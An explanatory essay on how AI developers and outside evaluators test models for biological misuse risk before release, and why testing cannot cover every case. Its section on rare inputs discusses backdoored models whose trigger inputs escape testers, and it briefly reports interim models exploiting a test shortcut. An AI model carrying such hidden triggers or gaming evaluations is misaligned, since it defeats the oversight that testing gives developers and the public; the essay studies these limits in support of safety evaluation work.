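# Testing AI systems for biological misuse risk before release, and why the tests cannot be exhaustive

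## What is being tested, and for whom

Pre-release evaluation for biological misuse tests how much an AI system could help someone cause serious harm with biology, and how well the developer's safeguards prevent it from giving that help. Developers do most of this testing themselves, and some also invite outside groups to take part. In 2025, several major developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) documents these releases in a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped produce.

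A score from such a test means little unless the reader knows which version of the model was tested and what kind of person the testers had in mind.

### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much useful work in the life sciences is dual-use. The World Health Organization's page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* applies the terms "dual-use research" and "dual-use research of concern" to work that could endanger public health if someone misused it, by accident or on purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models (models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text) to predict how the virus would change and to speed up vaccines and treatments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes this as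 a clear public benefit and adds that the same abilities can be misused.

Oversight of dual-use research is loose even where AI is not involved. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers do not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, and no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such work against its benefits. Some journals check manuscripts for dual-use potential, but these checks are voluntary and uneven. AI developers therefore had no established rules to adopt. Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers still lack clear, consistently applied boundaries around the model capabilities that matter most.

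The AI skills that worry testers are mostly the same ones that make the systems useful. In a 2025 post quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, OpenAI said that its models' abilities to reason over biological data and guide lab experiments drive medical progress, but could also help both novices and experts do harm. Looking at who the user is does not always distinguish harmful use from legitimate use either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of biological misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, researchers wanted help with studies that enhance dangerous viruses in order to understand them, a recognised but contested branch of science. Anthropic conceded that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated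 users hide it.

### Designing an experiment

To design an experiment, an AI system proposes a plan for answering a question, chooses methods, reads the results, revises the plan and repeats. With a chatbot, a person does the physical work and types in the results. An agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself using software tools, can search the literature, run the analysis and sometimes drive laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe one early system, Coscientist, that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to design chemical reactions, run them on automated hardware and improve them. Another system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan gene-editing experiments that then worked.

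Some recent tests measure parts of the loop separately. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes three exploratory tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026. Bio-Probe tests how well the model judges which experiments are worth trying. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI scores the estimates against 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new computational method for a prediction task, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur Research, an outside group, ran a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage check on its own initial findings. This simulation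 comes closest to testing the whole loop, but it leaves out the contaminated samples and handling errors that occur in a physical laboratory.

All of these systems are general-purpose language models, which take requests in ordinary words. Biological design models are a separate family that learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce predictions or new sequences. Testers can measure whether a language model refuses requests, but this measure hardly applies to biological design models, which mostly work on sequences rather than requests in words. Conversational refusal is also a poor fit as a safeguard for these models, as Chan and colleagues point out.

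The two families are becoming harder to separate. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not run them unaided. Developers also sell life-science versions of their general models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers one that the company offers through trust-based access. The document illustrates dual use, listing medicinal chemistry and genomics under beneficial capabilities and virology troubleshooting under the tests for severe risk.

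### Capability, safeguards and risk

A model's capability, the help a user can get from it, and the resulting likelihood of serious harm can differ widely, but people discussing a test result in public tend to conflate them.

To measure what a model can do, testers want to run it without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined several variants built on one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One variant ran without biological classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. Another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full set that public users would get. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work, the variant without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with roughly 22% for human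 experts. SecureBio calculated the model's score only from the questions it answered, and warns that the score does not describe the help available to ordinary users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model in the same line, shows how much the treatment of refusals matters. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up at the bench. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. The company's warning threshold for this test is 80%, so whether the model crosses it depends on how those questions are counted. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is cautious but probably an overestimate, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.

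What users can get is a matter of safeguards, and those need tests of their own. Anthropic set out a typical arrangement in its 2024 plans, with four layers:

- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the kind of user and allow exceptions for vetted partners
- classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time
- slower monitoring that examines conversations in more depth
- detection of, and rapid response to, jailbreaks (prompts that get round the protections)

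A safeguard test has to measure both whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it answers legitimate ones, because a model that refused everything would stop all misuse but be useless to biologists. BioTIER, one of SecureBio's tests, therefore mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that another OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best-performing models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

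The capability figure matters even when a model has good safeguards, because filters sometimes fail and developers may switch them off for customers they trust. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, users can remove the safeguards entirely, so capability is most of what testers can measure.

The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a successful attempt does. A capability test helps estimate only the chance of success, and only the part of it that depends on knowledge and planning. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They still judge the effect on overall risk substantially uncertain, because a would-be attacker also has to acquire equipment and regulated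 materials and then do difficult physical work. Some experts think those barriers remain high for novices.

Much of the direct evidence about risk is expert opinion. In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, described by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This result only shows what the experts believe, and "meaningfully" could mean an increase of almost any size.

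### The user in the threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what general route, and where AI would help. Testers care about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a specified alternative, usually the internet alone. The threat model's "who" matters because uplift depends on the people tested. Suppose that 5 people in 100 complete a task with the internet and 10 in 100 complete it with the model. The uplift can be described as a doubling or as five percentage points. If the testers had recruited a hundred professional virologists instead, perhaps 80 would have succeeded without the model, so the success rate could not have doubled.

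Developers refer to particular users when they define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at High. When Anthropic explained the extra protections on its 2025 model Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to "people with basic STEM backgrounds". In March 2025 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

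The labels mean different things at different companies, and even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 wording for the High level, as quoted by eWeek, refers to novices "with basic relevant training". That no longer describes someone with no training, and it seems close to Anthropic's science graduate. Anyone comparing two companies' statements about "novices" should check who each company means.

The distinction matters because the gain probably differs by type. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to benefit more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. An expert from a neighbouring field can use the model to fill a gap in knowledge, while a specialist mostly gains speed and a second opinion. Chan and colleagues also separate lone individuals from organised groups, who can pool skills and equipment, and from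 insiders, who already have access that model safeguards cannot take away. State programmes start from a high level, so their relative gain may be small, but a modest improvement could matter more there because of their staff and laboratories.

Much of this is reasoned expectation backed by few measurements. Experts also disagree about which group is most worrying. The national security experts in the survey named a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat, whereas Bengio and colleagues say it is still debated whether AI mainly enables novices or makes existing experts more efficient. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group. This seems right, but few tests do it yet.

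### Why testers use harmless stand-ins

The most direct test would be to ask people to make something dangerous, with and without the model, and compare the results. Hardly anyone can run this test. Besides the danger, Bengio and colleagues describe legal barriers and limited access to data. Researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trials with people carry the greatest legal risk. Much of the relevant data is classified, particularly data on how states use AI.

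Test results can also be information hazards, meaning information that may do harm simply by being shared. A detailed account of which dangerous questions a model answered well would help someone who wanted to misuse it. SecureBio withholds such material from its public reports, and uses a fixed set of topics and advice from academics, civil society and governments to help decide what is hazardous. It does not let developers use redaction to hide poor results, and it tells readers whether the missing parts would materially change the conclusions. Other reports vary in how much they disclose, and some evaluators publish no results at all, so outsiders have to take their conclusions largely on trust.

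Testers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those a harmful task would need. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of culturing low-risk bacteria and synthesising a pharmaceutical. In one computational task, OpenAI asks models to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The model sees measurements for about half of the changes and has to predict the rest. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI had chosen 0.60 as its warning line after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that the line was difficult to set.

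Predicting changes to a familiar protein, given half the data, is a more constrained task than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably cannot do the open-ended task. This inference is sensible, but while a low score is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, a high score would leave open whether it could do the dangerous task. The inference also assumes that the proxy is easier in the respects that matter, which could only be confirmed by testing the dangerous task directly, and nobody is permitted to do that.

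### From finished training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to reason through problems and to refuse certain requests. Testing starts on checkpoints from this process, before the model is final. The developer measures capability, compares the results with its thresholds, and decides which safeguards the model needs. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, says it also tests biological capability first and then checks that its safeguards are adequate. It says it brings in outside evaluators both before and after deployment.

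A developer's staff usually get a model before the public does. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before employees could use it, and then restricted internal access for an initial period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also used the next models internally before release. Release is therefore the last of several steps that widen access. Monitoring continues afterwards, which is how Anthropic's five disrupted cases came to light.

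Outside testers get access to a model shortly before its release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. On November 6 it received updated versions that were candidates for launch, and on November 13 it delivered its final report. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The evaluators had 18 days, including only one week with the launch candidates, to test a system that the public would use with tools and wordings no test list had anticipated.

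## Why every case cannot be tested

More time would have helped those evaluators, but it would not have let them test every case. People could use a model for biology in far more situations than any team can test. Testers therefore try a sample, and if nothing goes wrong in it, they can draw only limited conclusions about the situations they left out.

### Counting the situations

Each test of a language model covers one combination of the user's background, the stage of the work, the task, the software tools the model can use, the safeguards in force and the wording of the request. Changing any of these can change the result, and the number of possible combinations is the product of the number of options for each.

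Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers distinguish 5 user backgrounds, 10 stages of work, 20 types of task and 4 safeguard settings. The model also has 8 tools, each of which can be on or off, which makes 2⁸ = 256 sets of tools. That gives 5 × 10 × 20 × 4 × 256 = 1,024,000 combinations, and each could be tested with many different prompts.

Different wordings of the same request multiply the number of cases again, because wording can change the result. *Limitations*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, cites research in which performance varied by up to 76 percent when only the format of the examples in the prompt changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor syntax changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20 percent.

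Even a single prompt needs several runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting 100 times. Every model sometimes failed, for instance by answering a request it should have refused. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with only a few runs per prompt, rose with more runs, and levelled off only after a moderate number.

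Planning an experiment also takes more than one exchange, because the user tries an answer, runs into a problem and asks again. If each of ten exchanges can go in three directions, every starting combination leads to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conversations. The total for the invented example is then about 60 billion.

The problem is smaller than this count implies, because many of the combinations would produce much the same behaviour. All proposals for reducing the number of tests rely on this similarity in some form.

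The number of protein sequences a biological design model could propose grows exponentially with the protein's length. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so a protein of n amino acids has 20ⁿ possible sequences. A chain of 10 has about 10 trillion, and a chain of 100, which is short for a protein, has about 10¹³⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these sequences would do nothing of interest, but nobody can find the exceptions by checking every one.

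### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model gives a seriously harmful answer with probability p on each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that none of n tests produces such an answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician can set an upper limit for p at the largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of this result. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

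When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n for n above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff, following regulators' guidance, use this rule to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials.

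Whether a limit of 1% is reassuring depends on how many people use the model. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation because models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures. With a hypothetical million relevant requests, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers, and a rate of one in a million would mean one.

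How many tests would it take to find something that rare? Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the formula

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

where ε is the frequency of the behaviour, η is the chance of missing it that the tester will accept, and m is the number of queries. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 queries, 95% confidence of seeing it at least once takes 2,996 queries, and 99% confidence takes 4,606. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million, 95% confidence takes about 3 million.

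Running three million queries is feasible if a computer can grade the answers. But answers about experimental plans often need an expert grader, and at 15 minutes each, grading them all would take about 750,000 hours, or 375 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader would be much faster, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms for every three real cases. If it tended to miss the rare harmful answers, the results would show no problem even though the system had produced such answers.

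The formula also requires independent tests, but published results often come from tests that are not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while in a report on Google's Gemini, tasks were allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as n. Three hundred runs of one question put a limit on the failure rate for that question but provide little information about other questions. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of tests, readers cannot calculate a limit.

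Finding no harmful responses in testing is still useful evidence when the harm in question would be fairly common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much this evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 prompts without a harmful response (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark), the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it should fall only to about 44%. When one rate is again twice the other, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

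Kaur does not claim that biological misuse falls in that range. The rates are contested and mostly unmeasured, so nobody knows whether a feasible number of random tests would be enough.

### Dangerous cases that tests rarely reach

The calculation so far assumes that testers encounter the behaviour as often as users do. Srivastava also studies models for which this is false. Such a model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in the tests and common in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car on very few snowy days and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows. In biology, testers might write only short, self-contained questions, while a user uploads messy data from a half-finished project.

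A passive tester draws inputs at random from a fixed pool. If triggers are rare enough in the pool, the tester will probably never draw one. The unsafe model's answers will then be identical to a safe model's, and no analysis of them can tell the two models apart. Srivastava proves that when the number of queries times the trigger's frequency in the pool is at most one sixth, any method of estimating the risk must be wrong for at least one of the two models. The average error for that model is at least about a fifth of the extra risk that the triggers add in real use. The proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's outputs and has no data from real use.

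An adaptive tester uses earlier answers to choose each new question. For this case, Srivastava constructs a model whose triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs, so earlier answers don't help the tester decide where to look next. Every question then has the same small chance of hitting a trigger.

This second result is weaker than it sounds because a lottery also scatters the triggers thinly among users' requests, so they add little risk in use. For triggers with a frequency of one in a million, the error that the theorem guarantees is at most about one in four million. To make triggers common for users but still out of an adaptive tester's reach, Srivastava has to use cryptography, with whoever supplies the inputs in real use holding a secret key that the tester lacks. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model might hold such a key, but an ordinary user asking for help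 with an experiment would not.

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe the worst models one could construct and do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. Whether adaptive testers can do better on less extreme models is an open question. They probably can in experimental planning, because a model's answers on one step give clues to how well it will handle similar steps. The formula for the number of queries, which does not depend on these constructions, is the more useful result for biology.

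### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers had much the same argument in the early 1990s about the computers that had begun to fly aircraft. The usual requirement for the most critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how long a test would have to run to confirm such a figure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years.

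Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in real life but that testers can run quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. This could help with testing AI, because a project that would occupy a user for weeks might take a model minutes in simulation, so testers could run many of them. However, they also point out that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it, and certainly does for experimental plans.

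Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Claiming much higher reliability requires evidence from another source, and they examined what that source could be.

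Engineers can test a bridge or an engine part under a few heavy loads to cover all the lighter ones, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software generally can't be tested this way, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Language models are probably somewhat more predictable than conventional programs, since similar questions usually get similar answers, but they are too sensitive to wording for a few tests to cover all similar questions.

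A good track record gives limited assurance about the next model. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models caused no serious harm could therefore claim a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the sixth will cause none. Even that figure assumes the sixth model is similar to the first five. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products, and one seems hard to devise for AI models that gain new abilities with each release.

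Another hope was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, it should fail only when at least two versions fail together. AI developers reason similarly when they layer safeguards around a model. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent.

The experiments on software gave little support for the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe one in which 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A request subtle enough to get past one filter is probably more likely than average to get past the next.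 Layers still help, but testers have to measure how well they work together, which again means looking for rare events.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their main message and found it still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was now in doubt whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the judging of the answers. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

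The comparison with AI is imperfect. Regulators gave aircraft engineers an acceptable failure rate to meet, but Levy and Perl point out that no major AI law or framework states one. A low average failure rate is also less reassuring for AI, because people who want to misuse a model look for its failures on purpose, whereas aircraft software fails by accident.

### Aiming at the worst cases

Testers can also look for failures deliberately, rather than choosing biology questions at random from everything users ask. They pick the tasks that would matter most in a threat model, give the model good tools and remove its safeguards. If they only need to know whether a model has a capability at all, a few clear successes are enough to show that it does, and they don't need to test the millions of other combinations.

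Kaur shows that a well-targeted test can provide far more evidence than random prompts. Suppose a test procedure gets harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result, meaning the procedure gets no harmful help, then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Random prompts with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. The evidence depends on the gap between the two percentages, so a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides none.

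These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for biology. To measure the first, testers would need a model they already knew to be dangerous, and they would need to be sure that a clean result did not come from weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's best performance. They can also only test for dangers they have thought of. *Limitations* adds that very few people combine expertise in AI evaluation with expertise in biology and its threats, so few can choose well which dangers to test for.

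Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testers run short of hard tests. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 that should trigger a response. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which measures how well the tests there pick up an ability that the AI system really has. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. Because their mathematical model has no false alarms, this estimate is never higher than the true level, and it is usually lower.

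All the numbers in the exercise are illustrative. With moderate tests along the whole scale, the chance of never noticing that AI systems have crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If the tests become sparse above level 6, that chance rises to 40%, and if the threshold lies in the sparse region, it exceeds 80%. But if testers put all their effort into the top of the scale, they get little warning as models approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues conclude that testers should divide their effort between the most severe dangers and those near the current frontier. A single scale is a big simplification for biology, where a model can be strong at one kind of task and weak at another.

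Targeting tests is harder when the danger lies in a long sequence of steps. Models rarely complete the whole sequence, so testers often divide the task into milestones, start the model at each one from a prepared position, and check whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what testers can conclude if every one of these attempts fails. They find that the answer depends heavily on the consequences of a failed attempt.

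Suppose a task has four milestones, and a user has 20 attempts with a 10% chance of success on each. If every failure sends the user back to the beginning, the user needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.15%. If the user keeps earlier progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 13%. Experimental planning is mostly like the second case, because a person who gets a bad answer about one step can ask again and still has the notes and files from earlier steps.

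The same record of failures therefore supports very different claims, depending on how much progress a user keeps after each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, and ask how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 if every failure erases all progress, but only 10, hardly more than one working session, if the user keeps all progress.

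Even these figures assume that a model starting from a prepared position does at least as well as it would in real use, whatever happened in earlier steps. The milestone tests cannot check this assumption. Suppose 1 user in 100 is skilled enough to succeed at every step with the model's help, and everyone else fails at every step. Testing each step separately with randomly chosen users would give a success rate of 1% per step. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1 in 10,000, but the real chance that a user completes both is 1 in 100. This sort of dependence seems likely in biology, where background knowledge helps at every stage.

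### Letting some tasks stand in for others

A model that does well on one biology test usually does well on others. If scores on related tasks are correlated, testers can measure a few and predict the rest, and most of the million combinations in the invented example would not need testing. This is the best reason to think that the raw count overstates the difficulty, and every test that substitutes a harmless task for a dangerous one relies on this correlation.

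Predicting a new model's scores from earlier models' results assumes that the pattern in those results continues in the new model and extends to tasks nobody has tested. Even when two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, predictions of one from the other have errors about 44% as large as the original spread of scores. That is accurate enough to rank models, but it may not be accurate enough to determine which side of a threshold a model is on.

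Long plans magnify these errors. Suppose the related tests suggest that a model gets each step right between 80% and 90% of the time. For a plan of ten steps that all have to be right, the chance of success is then between 11% and 35%. A user who notices and corrects mistakes would do better than either figure, but the scores on single steps do not measure how much better.

Correlation between answers also makes a test with no failures less informative. Suppose a test has 300 questions, 15 on each of 20 topics, and answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 300 questions carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 8%, rather than the 1% that the 3/n rule gives for 300 independent questions. Testers who use correlation to justify a small test should not also count every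 question in it as independent.

### Testing every pair of factors

Software testers handle large numbers of combinations with combinatorial testing, called pairwise testing when it covers pairs. Many faults appear only when two settings occur together, and very few need five or six. So testers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once, and leave out most of the larger combinations.

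In the invented example, the two factors with the most values are the 20 types of task and the 10 stages of work, so covering every pair of these takes at least 200 tests. If carefully arranged, the same 200 tests can also cover every pair among the backgrounds, tools and safeguard settings. Testers would then run about one combination in 5,000. With 30 runs of each test to allow for randomness, and 15 minutes of grading per run, the job would take 1,500 hours, which a small team could manage in a few months. Covering every group of three factors would take at least 1,000 tests.

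This is a sensible way to plan an evaluation when testers can list the settings, and it would expose simple gaps such as a filter that stops working when a particular tool is on. It works less well for wording and conversations, which testers cannot reduce to a short list of values. It also assumes that a test gives the same result each time, or that testers repeat it often enough to see the variation.

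Dangerous help with a long project may well depend on more than two factors at once. Suppose it requires a particular background, stage and task, and two particular tools. These five factors have 5 × 10 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 combinations. Each test covers one combination, so 200 tests cover at most 5%. The dangerous combination could easily be among the rest, unless an expert has deliberately included it in the tests.

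### Certifying a stated domain

Levy and Perl accept that nobody can certify an AI system for every possible input, so they propose certifying it for some. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and defines the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range, and the system passes if the bound is low enough. Other people can repeat the test to check the result. The first step is valuable in itself because it requires the authority to state publicly how much risk is acceptable.

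The tool, called RoMA, works on neural networks that sort inputs into categories. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer, including in cases too rare to have appeared in the sample. This avoids waiting for actual failures, which is what makes the 3/n rule so demanding. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's results were within 1% of the true values.

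The procedure covers a whole category of inputs by averaging the results for many randomly chosen examples and adding a margin of error from a general result called Hoeffding's inequality. This margin shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a car's emergency braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours. Reducing the margin to one in a billion, at 99% confidence, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples. They present the braking case as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real system.

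When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after transformation. The method's formal guarantee requires that curve, so it does not hold in these cases, although the estimates were still close to the truth in one check (94.44% against 94.61%). The tool is even less suited to multi-step plans, because a plan has no single wrong answer whose confidence the tool could record. The method also excludes deliberate attacks by design, and these are the main concern in biological misuse.

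Without any special tool, testers can certify a more modest claim about the failure rate on a fixed pool of requests. They could write a large pool of planning requests, draw 3,000 at random, and have experts grade the answers. If none contained serious harmful help, testers could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that pool was below 1 in 1,000. This would be useful for comparing one version of a model with the next, but it would apply only to someone who asks one question from the pool. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, unless the developer noticed and closed the account first.

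## Why failing a test does not prove inability

A model may fail a task that it could do with a better prompt, more tools or more time. Its score then understates its ability, however many tests the testers run. This problem is separate from the statistical limits above, which apply even when every test result is accurate.

Developers have often treated low scores as evidence of safety. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that AI companies implicitly relied on the argument that a model that could not do well on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone create a bioweapon. Developers mostly can no longer use this argument to rule out help to novices, because leading models now outscore experts on many of the quizzes. They still use it for more advanced abilities. For example, OpenAI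 ran GPT-6 Astra on six tests related to its Critical threshold, two of which it is retiring, and the model fell short of the warning line on all six.

### Lower bounds

A test can show that a model is able to do at least a certain amount, but not that it is unable to do more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument about AI testing in general. A model may have failed a task because the testers used it badly, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

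On a 2024 software security benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at 5% of one type of task. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded at 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Anyone who took 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 20.

A model's score on a test depends on the method used to elicit its answers, which includes the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training. Testers try a set of methods and report the best score they get. The model's full capability is the best score over all possible methods, which must be at least as high, so the reported score is a lower bound on that capability.

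Attackers, like testers, do not have every possible method. If testers try every method open to attackers, their score is an upper bound on what attackers can get from the model, even though it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The upper bound fails if testers leave out a method that attackers use, if attackers gain new methods after release, or if the model performs worse in tests than in real use.

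A high score also needs interpretation. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but real tasks do not come from that set. Models can also find shortcuts. In one test it is retiring, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Some interim model versions worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had only one correct answer. Anyone who knew this could have scored 20% by guessing, but GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. The test could therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of biology.

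### Weak elicitation

Some of the best recent evidence that testers underestimate models comes from varying the models' computing budgets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested recent models with budgets ranging from small to very large, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

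Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a token budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a whole research project.

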